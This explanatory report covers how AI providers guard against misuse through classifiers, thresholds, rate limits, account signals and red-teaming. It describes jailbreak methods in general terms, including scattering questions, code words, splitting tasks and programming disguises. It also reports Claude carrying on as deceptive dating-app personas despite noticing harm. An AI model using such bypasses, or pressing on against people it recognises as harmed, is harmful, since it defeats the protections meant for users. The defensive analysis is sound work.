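# Rate limits, account signals and red-teaming alongside content classifiers against deliberate abuse of AI services

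## How an AI service is guarded, and who tries to abuse it

An AI service is a large language model (a program that answers written requests) that a company runs on its own computers and offers to customers over the internet. People use it through a chat page or an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. Most want help with code, letters or homework, but a few want things the company forbids, such as instructions for a weapon, working malware or propaganda in bulk.

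The main barrier to abuse is the content classifier, a separate model that reads a request, an answer or both and decides whether to block the exchange. It judges one exchange at a time, but a deliberate abuser can try again, split the work into harmless-looking pieces or open a new account. So providers also limit how fast anyone can send requests, judge accounts by their history, and pay people to attack the whole system and report what they find.

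### The path of a request

Suppose a customer wants help breaking into a company's network. He first has to sign up. The provider takes an email address, and perhaps a phone number or a payment card, and issues an API key, a secret string sent with each of his requests. The provider now has some facts about him but doesn't know his plans. Services can choose how much information to require. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, written for companies that build on its models, recommends registration and login, and adds that asking for a credit card or an ID card lowers the risk further.

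His request then reaches the gateway, the server that every request passes through first. The gateway matches the key to an account and records how many requests the account sends, how much text they contain, and which network address they come from. These records don't show what the requests are about, so a thousand requests for recipes look the same as a thousand requests for malware.

Next, the input classifier checks the text of the request alone, because the model has not yet written an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used this limitation to get past Anthropic's earlier input classifier. They scattered a harmful question through a long, innocent-looking text, so that it was pieced together only once the model began to reply.

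If the input classifier lets the request through, the model itself may still refuse, because its developer trained it to refuse certain kinds of help. These refusals are a useful layer because the model works with everything in the conversation, but an input called a jailbreak can get it to give help that its developer meant it to refuse. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026), its safety report on the GPT-6 Astra model, that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one jailbreak in twelve for the other layers to stop.

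An output classifier then checks the answer. If it reads only the answer, it can miss harmful content that the model has written in code words, because the request contains the key to the code. Anthropic's newer design, the exchange classifier, avoids this by reading the answer alongside the request, in batches, while the model is still writing. Even so, such a classifier normally reads one conversation without the customer's other conversations. OpenAI says it has widened the context of its monitoring for users it considers high-risk, so this limit is partly a matter of cost and design.

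Finally, the provider may log the exchange and review the account later. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, scores customers on how often its classifiers flag their traffic, how severe the flagged content is, and signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts. An automated system, which may be a language model, reviews a sample of the suspicious material, and an employee may step in when the automated result is too uncertain. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may suspend access if the abuse continues.

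Reviewers at this late stage see the most, because they can compare hundreds of exchanges. But some customers who handle confidential data get permission to opt out. Microsoft then neither stores their exchanges for abuse monitoring nor lets its staff read them, though automated checks may continue at the moment of use. Microsoft concedes that detection may be less accurate as a result. Review also happens after the user has received an answer. Anthropic banned a skilled user who was building tools to collect leaked passwords for security cameras and force access to the cameras, but it does not know whether he ever got the tools to work.

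### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier typically scores how harmful an exchange looks, say from 0 to 1. The provider chooses a threshold, and the system flags any exchange that scores above it, recording that the exchange looked harmful. Usually the system also blocks the exchange. A flag on legitimate use is a false positive, and a harmful exchange that scores below the threshold is a missed attack.

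Take an invented service that handles 100,000 harmless exchanges and 100 harmful ones in a day:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | False positives | Share of flags that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 85 | 15 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 lets through 4,950 more harmless exchanges and 35 more attacks. No setting minimizes both errors, because the scores of the two groups overlap. A computer security teacher and an attacker may type the same sentence, and a threshold low enough to stop the attacker also stops the teacher. To reduce both errors at once, the provider needs a classifier that separates the groups better, or information beyond the sentence itself.

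Attacks are rare, so even a decent classifier mostly flags innocent users. This problem, shown in the last column, causes more trouble in practice than people expect. At the middle setting, 500 of the 585 flags are mistakes, so a provider that banned every account at its first flag would mostly ban innocent users.

One way for providers to balance refusals against protection is to decide how many refusals users will tolerate, then accept whatever protection that limit allows. For some of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Another way is to assign a weight to each type of error. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate in *Building Production-Ready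 Probes For Gemini*.

Weighting the false-positive rate ten times as heavily as the missed-attack rate still treats each missed attack as worse than a false alarm, because ordinary exchanges far outnumber attacks. In the invented service, one percentage point of false positives is 1,000 exchanges and one percentage point of missed attacks is a single exchange, so one missed attack counts as much as 100 false alarms. False alarms over security questions that resemble attacks get only two fifths of the weight on missed attacks, so wrongly blocking a security teacher counts for less than wrongly blocking a member of the general public.

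A threshold can also be low where the consequence is mild. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues built, a classifier that needed little compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier that needed more. The second check only uses extra computing time, whereas blocking a tenth of all customers would ruin a service.

### Casual rule-breakers and motivated adversaries

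Most people who ask for something forbidden are curious, bored or unaware of the rule. They get a refusal, perhaps reword the question once, and leave. The figures in the table fairly describe how well the service is guarded against them.

A motivated adversary wants the result enough to spend time, money and accounts on it, and so can make many attempts. Suppose the service runs at the middle threshold and misses 15% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Real attempts are not independent, because rewordings of one bad idea tend to fail together, while a person who learns from each failure improves. Still, a classifier whose miss rate looks tolerable for a single exchange can be nearly useless against someone who keeps trying for a few hours.

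An abuser can also split the task. A request for a complete attack plan looks harmful, but ten separate questions about network software may not, because an administrator might ask any of them. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues include conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns in their training and test data. An abuser can also post a working jailbreak on a forum or sell it, which saves others the effort of finding it. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login details.

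The most valuable thing to share is a universal jailbreak, one that works for nearly any forbidden request. Researchers disagree on how strict that definition should be. Cunningham and colleagues count a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in one subject. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a much stricter definition, a mechanical recipe that turns any question into a form that gets the same answer an unguarded model would give. A company that reports "no universal jailbreak found" is making a weaker claim under the stricter definition, so the definition it used is worth checking.

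Adversaries also differ greatly in their resources. A lone novice has little experience in the field and, as Clymer and colleagues define the term, less than $30,000 to spend. A criminal group has skills, tools and a business to run. Anthropic (2025), for example, describes an operator who used the company's model, Claude, to run political influence networks for several clients. An organisation with thousands of accounts, such as a firm that covertly collects a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model, can spread its traffic so thinly that no single account stands out.

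A measure that stops a novice may barely slow an organisation. For example, requiring an ID card at sign-up is a serious obstacle for someone with only one ID card, but someone who can buy verified accounts from others can get around it. So a claim that a service is "safe against misuse" means little unless readers know which adversary it refers to.

### Model providers and product builders

People often use a model through a tutoring app, a coding tool or a shop's help desk instead of dealing directly with the company that runs it. The company that built the product sends the user's text to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places login, access control and the user interface in the application layer, outside the model. The builder therefore has the user's email address, payment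 record and click history, while the provider has the text and the builder's API key, which ten thousand users may share.

A provider that finds weapons questions in a tutoring app's traffic cannot tell from the API key whether one student sent them all or two hundred students sent one each. The app's builder could tell, but may have no classifier to detect the questions. The provider's bluntest remedy is to cut off all of the app's users. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a check under which an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

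The usual fix is for the builder to attach a code for the end user to each request, typically a hash of the user's email address, which scrambles the address so that it isn't revealed. OpenAI calls this code a safety identifier and can block a single identifier. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the same arrangement for an intermediary, whose gateway passes the codes to several model providers.

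The scheme depends on the builder's cooperation. OpenAI recommends the identifiers but does not require them, and Anthropic also leaves the choice to the customer. A block achieves little if the builder lets the same person register again under a new address, so OpenAI asks builders to prevent that. Mistaken blocks are also a serious problem, because OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

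A builder also has controls that no provider has. It can require a login, limit the length of requests, offer a menu instead of a free text box, or throttle and suspend its own users. For example, a malware author can do very little with a shop's help desk that only returns prewritten answers.

Cloud hosting can further divide the work of guarding a service. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure, OpenAI cannot see the requests and answers, so Microsoft is responsible for reviewing them for abuse.

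### What rate limits, account signals and red-teaming add

The person who tries ten times at the middle threshold probably gets through, but on average he also collects eight or nine flags. A service that only blocks exchanges doesn't use that evidence.

A rate limit caps how much one caller may do in a given time, which slows repeated attempts at abuse. It doesn't stop a single well-aimed request and barely slows someone who needs only ten attempts in an hour. It is more of an obstacle to programs that search for jailbreaks, which may send thousands of requests, and to anyone collecting answers in bulk, which takes even more.

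Account signals are facts about an account beyond the current exchange, such as past flags, payment details or links to other accounts. With them, the provider can consider the eight or nine flags together. One flag is most likely a false positive, as the table shows, but eight on one account in an afternoon are hard to explain innocently, unless the account is the security teacher's. The provider can then base its response on the account's history as well as the current message. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests, those that serve both legitimate and harmful ends, from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. An adversary who spreads his ten tries over ten accounts leaves at most one flag on each, and the provider then has to find out that the accounts are linked.

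Red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission, measures how much work it takes to beat all the other safeguards together. It provides a measurement that those safeguards lack, but does not block abuse itself. Clymer and colleagues propose recording how many forbidden requests each paid attacker gets answered over time, and adding time to the attacker's total for every account he would have lost. The developer can then compare those hours with the time the model's help would save a real novice. If getting past the safeguards takes more time than the answers would save, the novice has little reason to try.

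## What a content classifier stops and what it lets through

The best published evidence for content classifiers comes from Anthropic, which has described two generations of them and how people broke them. Both generations cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Few customers have a reason to ask for detailed help with these, so a classifier can block such help without blocking much else.

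### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic announced the first generation, Constitutional Classifiers, in February 2025. The name comes from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content users may and may not get. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. The company had Claude write many example requests and answers for each kind of content, then translated them into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. It trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. If attackers find a new approach, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

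Anthropic invited outsiders to break an early prototype of its classifiers, for a prize of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then tested an improved version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. Of these, 86% worked without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. The classifiers increased the computing needed by 23.7%.

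Later testers still got past the classifier, mostly with the scattered questions and code words that Anthropic then built its exchange classifier to catch. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such jailbreaks to a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore get a worse answer than an ordinary user would. But the gap between the two results suggests that a cleverer disguise could reduce accuracy even less.

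The second generation, Constitutional Classifiers++, appeared in January 2026. It starts with a check called a linear probe. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model in Google's Gemma family, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe's computation at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. One alarming word can make the score jump, so the system averages the score over recent tokens, and an exchange has to look harmful for a while before it counts as harmful.

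If the averaged score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second stage, an exchange classifier fine-tuned from the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the exchange classifier. The two work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. This is probably because the classifier uses the text, while the probe uses what happens inside the model.

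The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the check that needs more computing power rarely runs. The whole system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of Anthropic's first exchange classifier, which ran on all traffic. That classifier needed 50% more computing power than the 2025 design, so the saving over the 2025 design is closer to thirtyfold.

### What the red-teaming found

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They rebuilt the 2025 design for this purpose, so its figures differ from the ones Anthropic first published.

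| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long trial of the new system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It means one flag in 2,000 exchanges, or 50 a day at a service with 100,000 daily exchanges. The rebuilt 2025 design refused 0.073% on real traffic, so the new system cuts refusals by about a third. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, which makes the improvement look more than sevenfold, but that figure was the increase in refusals in a sample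 of 5,000 conversations and was too small to distinguish from chance. The two systems developed between the 2025 design and the final version refused even less than the final version, whose main advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

Paid red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours looking for one strategy that would make the final system answer all eight CBRN questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from what an unguarded model would write. The claim of "no universal jailbreak" meant that no strategy got all eight answers with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers.

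One strategy got answers to more than five of the eight questions, and its inventor took 30 hours to find it. This strategy may well count as universal under the paper's looser definition, which requires answers to only a majority of the questions. An attacker with six good answers out of eight also has quite a lot of useful information.

The drop from five high-risk jailbreaks to one is weak evidence that the final system is harder to break than the one before it. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 such jailbreaks on average. If these jailbreaks occur at random, a system no better than the earlier one would produce one or none about half the time. Even the 2025 design would do so about 12% of the time. The test conditions also changed, because red-teamers on the last two systems got sample questions, grading checklists and a larger top prize, which should have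 made them more effective.

A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that better-equipped people would find. Nobody in the programme found a jailbreak that got the system with two classifiers and no probe to answer all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Even with these reservations, this is a strong defence. An informed and well-paid attacker needed 30 hours to get most of the way, and ordinary customers hardly notice the system.

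### How other filters compare

Outside researchers have mostly tested filters that anyone can download or rent. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published attack methods against several models, using 417 harmful requests and six filters. Earlier studies had usually attacked models without filters. Once filters checked both the request and the answer, at least one of them detected nearly every method, so the success rates in the earlier studies probably overstate the danger to a real service.

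An attack method that at least one filter catches can still get past a service's defenses, because the service may run only one filter and the attacker chooses the method. In the tests on the small model Llama-2-7B, a method that disguises the request as a programming task got past OpenAI's moderation filter 81% of the time, Meta's Llama Guard 39% of the time, and o3, a general OpenAI model asked to judge the text, 2% of the time. Getting past the filter did not guarantee a harmful answer, since the model gave one to just 19% of these requests even with no filter in place.

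*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared specialised filters with general models that were simply asked whether a request was harmful. The table gives the share of harmful requests each detected in four of the paper's eleven categories. Judging by the percentages, each category had about 30 requests, so small differences mean little.

| Filter or model | CBRN weapons | Malware and hacking | Fraud and deception | Disinformation |
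|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 7% | 0% | 3% |
| Lakera Guard | 63% | 90% | 83% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70% | 80% | 87% | 47% |
| NeMo | 100% | 93% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 97% | 97% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 97% | 70% |

The zeros are for requests with no disguise. Prompt Guard, a Meta product, stands out because it detected nearly all the disguised requests in most of the tests by Xin and colleagues. It seems to detect the style of a jailbreak rather than the harm in a question. If such a filter is a service's only protection, attackers can get past it by asking for harmful content directly.

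NeMo, the best of the specialised filters, is a general model (GPT-3.5) with a carefully written prompt. Anthropic's classifiers also start from general language models, but Mariaccia and colleagues could not test them. Their test covered only single requests, not answers or longer conversations, and the models in it are well behind today's.

A separate check is useful even when the main model is capable, because the model may answer requests that it can recognize as harmful. In tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests that it labeled harmful when asked to classify them, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

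### Retries

Suppose a classifier lets through one harmful attempt in 1,000. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 1,000 times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. After 3,000 attempts, the probability is about 95%. A program that sends one attempt a second makes 1,000 attempts in about 17 minutes.

Rewordings of one idea tend to fail together, so real attempts are not independent and the figure of 63% can be far too high. An attacker might have ten ideas and word each of them in 100 ways. If one idea in 1,000 works, and a working idea works in any wording, the average success rate per attempt is still one in 1,000. But the attacker has had only ten independent chances, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%.

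Attackers also learn, which can make the figure far too low. In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If successes were equally likely on any day, all four would fall in the last two days less than 1% of the time. Some of the delay arose because eight questions take time and Anthropic only announced cash prizes on the third day. But participants could also learn as they went, because an automatic grader showed them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough and the classifiers stayed the same all week. Outside such a test, attackers don't have that grader, and providers can fix weaknesses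 once they find them.

A version of the formula in *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) doesn't assume independence. If each new attempt has at least probability r of working after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of success within N attempts is at least 1 − (1 − r)^N. This minimum depends heavily on how the success rate changes after a long run of failures. The rate falls towards zero for an attacker who has run out of ideas, which makes the minimum very low, but it may rise for one who is still learning.

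In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an automated attack that got past deployed classifiers. The attack triggered many flags before it succeeded, and a provider could use those flags as evidence against the account running it.

### Harm that no single exchange contains

Unlike retries, some operations involve no request that a classifier could in principle recognise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 real people. The studio advertised the service as fully human, and users paid for in-app coins to keep chatting.

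Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, which is fewer than 100 per user. The studio's instructions looked like those of ordinary role-play or companion apps, which are legal and popular. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude's reasoning touched on the harm, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but Claude carried on.

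A better classifier would not have helped much. The harm came from what the studio told its users and how it charged them, and neither was visible in the chats. The studio also hired real people for the video calls, about one for every three AI personas, so a suspicious user who asked for a call might get one. A provider could block all companion role-play, but that would also shut out every honest companion app.

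Other operators split a recognisably harmful project into harmless pieces. An Iranian operator used free Claude accounts to build malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten of his direct, openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less effective when he broke the project into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. A Russian buyer used Claude to get round European trade controls on goods with military uses. He asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which honest purchasing clerks also need for their daily work.

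These cases require different kinds of evidence. Read together, the Iranian operator's sessions could reveal malware being built, so a classifier that reviews several sessions at once might catch it. Comparing the dating chats would reveal thousands of similar companions, which is suspicious, but a large, honest companion service would look much the same. To tell the two apart, the provider would need to examine the apps themselves or find out who was behind the accounts. Batch-level monitoring, which searches many exchanges for patterns instead of judging each one alone, can show a provider where to start looking.

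### Requests that serve two purposes

In biology, a provider may read everything and still not know whether it is seeing abuse. Anthropic's 2026 report describes five cases of biological research that worried the company, and in the last three its classifiers largely let the work through. The report does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

In the third case, a customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. The application contained nothing that Anthropic's classifier is set to block. The customer had come through a proxy reseller, which sells access through accounts it controls and so hides the real users. The account used in this case served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

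In the fourth case, a researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a program for designing new molecules from them. The stated goal was new painkillers and other medicines, though some of the material could also have led to paralysing agents. The fifth researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, again with mostly medical aims. He also told Claude to keep the identity of some substances vague in his progress reports. That is odd, but researchers also keep unpublished work vague for commercial reasons.

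Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could kill many people, so it was working as intended when it let the fourth and fifth cases through. Both researchers lost their accounts because they used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, not because of the content of their work.

The classifier did better when it had a clear target. In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning work to make bird flu better adapted to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked that kind of work, so he had to use Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these two models gave him little more than clerical help.

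Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot be the only layer of protection for work like the last three cases. Nobody can reliably infer a user's intent from highly technical text, so no single setting can allow the good uses and prevent the bad ones. The company has since restricted a wide range of dual-use biology on its newer Claude Fable 5, which makes misuse harder but also denies honest biologists some useful help. Anthropic thinks vetted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities.

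### Why more context may not help

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, from July 2026, gives a mathematical argument that collecting more context before deciding on a request fails if an attacker can copy an honest user's side of the conversation. Such context includes users' answers about who they are, what the work is for and who authorised it.

A request to analyse a weakness in a computer system may come from a tester hired by the owner or from an intruder. The paper considers four possible answers, from a refusal to a complete working attack. The scores below are invented and run from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible).

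| Answer | Value to the hired tester | Value to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on protecting the system | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Explanation of the weakness | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Complete working attack | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Suppose the provider wants testers to get a value of at least 0.7 on average. Explaining the weakness achieves this with the least help to intruders, who get 0.4. Randomly mixing protective advice with complete attacks, for example, also gives testers 0.7, but it gives intruders about 0.53. In the paper, Γ(q) is the lowest value intruders can be held to when honest users must get q, so Γ(0.7) is 0.4 here.

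Even if the service can ask unlimited questions, it must decide how to answer from what it observes beforehand. An intruder who gives the same replies as a tester therefore gets the same answers, and the help he receives cannot fall below 0.4. A better classifier doesn't change this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the intruder from the tester. The provider can have any two of the following, but not all three: a useful service, a firm limit below Γ(q) on help to attackers, and access for anyone without proof of identity.

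Most attackers imitate honest users imperfectly, so a check can flag a larger share of impostors than of honest users. If δ is the largest gap between those shares that any check could achieve, the intruder's minimum falls by at most δ. For example, if the best check has a gap of 10 percentage points, the minimum of 0.4 can fall to 0.3 but no lower. With a gap of 40 points or more, the argument sets no lower limit.

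Much therefore depends on how well attackers can imitate honest users, which the paper does not measure for any deployed service. It cites earlier research in which attackers who had studied the defences beat most of the twelve tested more than 90% of the time, and a real hacking campaign in which the attackers falsely claimed to work for a legitimate security organisation. This is decent evidence that a skilled attacker can tell a convincing story. A novice would find it harder because he may not know what a professional would ask or how to answer a follow-up question, and the theorem does not account for the time he would need to learn this.

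The argument is also consistent with the success of Constitutional Classifiers, because it only applies when a provider must give honest users something valuable that attackers could use too. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for full instructions for a nerve agent, so a provider can refuse everyone and lose very little. The argument fits dual-use biology much better, where it supports Anthropic's view that reading the text more carefully won't be enough.

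The paper's proposed solution is evidence that an attacker cannot copy and that predicts how someone will use the answer, such as a verified role. Anthropic's cases suggest that the second condition will be hard to meet. The people in them appear to be working scientists, some on state-supported programmes, and many could probably prove it. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they could have passed an identity check and answered every question about their purpose honestly.

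## Setting rate limits at the gateway

Setting a rate limit means deciding whom to count, what to count, how to count it, and what happens when a caller reaches the limit. Most published advice deals with cost and overload. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, recommends rate limits against "unbounded consumption", which happens when an application lets people run a model as much as they like. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers attacks meant to overload a service, run up its bill or copy its model, but not attempts to get forbidden answers. A limit that follows this advice may therefore do little against someone looking for a jailbreak.

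### Whom to count

OWASP recommends limiting how many requests a "single source entity" can make, but doesn't define that entity. The gateway has several options:

| Counted by | Who slips through | Who suffers by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| IP address (the caller's network address) | Anyone who switches between networks | Everyone behind a shared address, such as a school's |
| API key | A customer who creates more keys | Colleagues who share a key |
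| End user of a product | Someone who registers again | Few people, if everyone has their own login |
| Organisation | Someone who signs up as several organisations | All the customer's staff and end users |
| Payment method | Holders of several cards, and users of free accounts | A firm that pays for many teams with one card |

Large providers mostly count usage by customer. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes limits for each organisation and each project within it. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes limits for each organisation, and Google counts by project. Creating more API keys therefore doesn't raise a customer's limits with any of the three, though a second Google project may bring a second allowance.

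All three companies raise the limits as a customer builds up a record of use or payment. OpenAI's highest tier requires $1,000 in payments, and Google's requires the same sum plus 30 days since the first payment. The wait probably prevents more abuse than the payment requirement, because a stolen card may not keep working for a month. Anthropic may start new organisations below its standard limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse.

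A limit on any one unit in the table misses some abusers, so it makes sense to combine several limits and apply whichever the caller reaches first. An IP limit is most useful on the sign-up page, where the gateway has little other information about the caller. After login, a limit per user catches an individual, and a limit per payment card catches some of the people who open several accounts.

### Identifying end users to the provider

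OpenAI's standard limits don't apply to individual end users, so the builder of a product has to set limits for each user. OpenAI suggests making these daily, weekly or monthly. Google offers app builders a ready-made setting for per-user limits in its Firebase AI Logic toolkit, as its *Rate limits and quotas* explains.

The builder can count requests, but the provider's classifiers detect the harmful ones. If the builder attaches a hashed identifier for the end user to each request, the provider can count refusals per user instead of for the whole app. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, warns in its *User tracking* guide that requests without an identifier all share one identity. A block that one user triggers can then affect the builder's whole account.

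OpenAI takes the identifier in its `safety_identifier` field, which replaced an older `user` field, and Anthropic takes it in `metadata.user_id`. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* asks builders who send the identifier to hash it cryptographically, and says the identifier helps the company pinpoint violations. Vercel's gateway puts the identifier in the right field for each provider.

Each person's identifier has to stay the same, but OpenAI doesn't carry it over between its APIs or sessions, so a builder who offers both text and voice has to send it separately for each. For visitors without a login, OpenAI accepts a session ID instead. But a visitor who starts a new session gets a new ID, so limits tied to session IDs are weak against a persistent abuser.

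A plain hash of an email address also gives less privacy than it seems to, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. Builders can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation. But two products with different keys produce different hashes for the same person, so a provider can't use the hashes to notice that someone is abusing both.

### What to count

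Counting requests is simplest, but one request can contain a single question or fifty. OpenAI advises customers who reach their request limit to put several tasks into each request. A limit on tokens accounts for the size of each request. The gateway doesn't know in advance how long an answer will be, so Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them. It excludes from the input count most repeated text that it has stored from earlier requests. With a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute, a customer whose input is 80% stored text can send 10 million. This makes sense for protecting computing capacity, but it makes the count a less accurate measure of how much the customer is doing.

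Spending limits mainly protect customers, such as when someone steals their API key. For the lowest paid tier, Google lists a limit of $10 in any ten minutes and a billing cap of $250. Where both apply, a thief needs just over four hours to reach the cap. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its risk list in August, and the security firm Citadelo reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. One reason is that an automated agent can turn one request into many. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) therefore recommends hard spending caps and "circuit breakers" that stop an agent caught in a loop.

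A service can also cap parallel sessions. A person rarely holds more than a few conversations at once, so fifty parallel sessions suggest a program or a shared account.

Counting refused requests is the most direct way to limit attempts at abuse. The closest published example is OpenAI's warning to organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests, though OpenAI doesn't say how many requests trigger it.

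A refusal limit is harder to build than a volume limit, because a request is refused only after it has passed through the gateway. The classifier has to report each block back to the gateway. If the model itself refuses, the refusal is ordinary text, and the service needs another check to detect it. Each refusal is also recorded after a delay, so a program that sends 500 requests at once can get them all in before the count reaches ten. To prevent this, the gateway can deduct one refusal from the account's allowance when each request starts and restore it if the request turns out to be harmless.

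### The counting algorithm

Anthropic uses a common algorithm called the token bucket. The "tokens" in the name are permits to send a request and have nothing to do with pieces of text. It works like this:

1. Each caller has a bucket that holds at most B permits and starts full.
2. New permits arrive at a steady rate of r per second. If the bucket is full, they are lost.
3. Each request uses up one permit.
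4. If the bucket is empty, the request fails or waits.

A caller can make at most B + rt requests in any period of t seconds, because the bucket holds at most B permits at the start and another rt arrive. With B = 10 and r = 1, the limit is 70 requests in a minute and 3,610 in an hour, so the initial burst hardly matters over longer periods.

The gateway only has to store two numbers for each caller, the permits left and the time of the last update. If a caller with 3 permits comes back after 4 seconds, the gateway adds 4 and the caller has 7. After an hour away, the caller has 10, the most the bucket can hold. To limit text instead of requests, the gateway deducts one permit for each token.

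A fixed window counts requests over a set period and then starts again from zero. Google resets its daily quotas at midnight Pacific time, so a customer with a quota of 1,000 could send 1,000 requests just before midnight and another 1,000 just after. A sliding window avoids this by always looking back over the most recent period, as Google does for its ten-minute spending limits. The table compares ways to enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute:

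| Method | Most requests in any 60 seconds | What the gateway stores per caller |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 120 | One counter and the start of the window |
| Sliding window | 60 | The time of each recent request, up to 60 |
| Token bucket, B = 60 | 120 | Permits left and time of last update |
| Token bucket, B = 5 | 65 | Permits left and time of last update |

A token bucket with a large B therefore allows bursts as big as a fixed window does. With a small B, legitimate software that sends a few requests together may get errors. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second.

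The choice among these methods matters little against a jailbreak search that lasts for days, because they all allow about the same number of attempts in the long run. A sliding window works well for a limit of ten refusals a day, because the gateway only has to store ten timestamps per account.

### What happens at the limit

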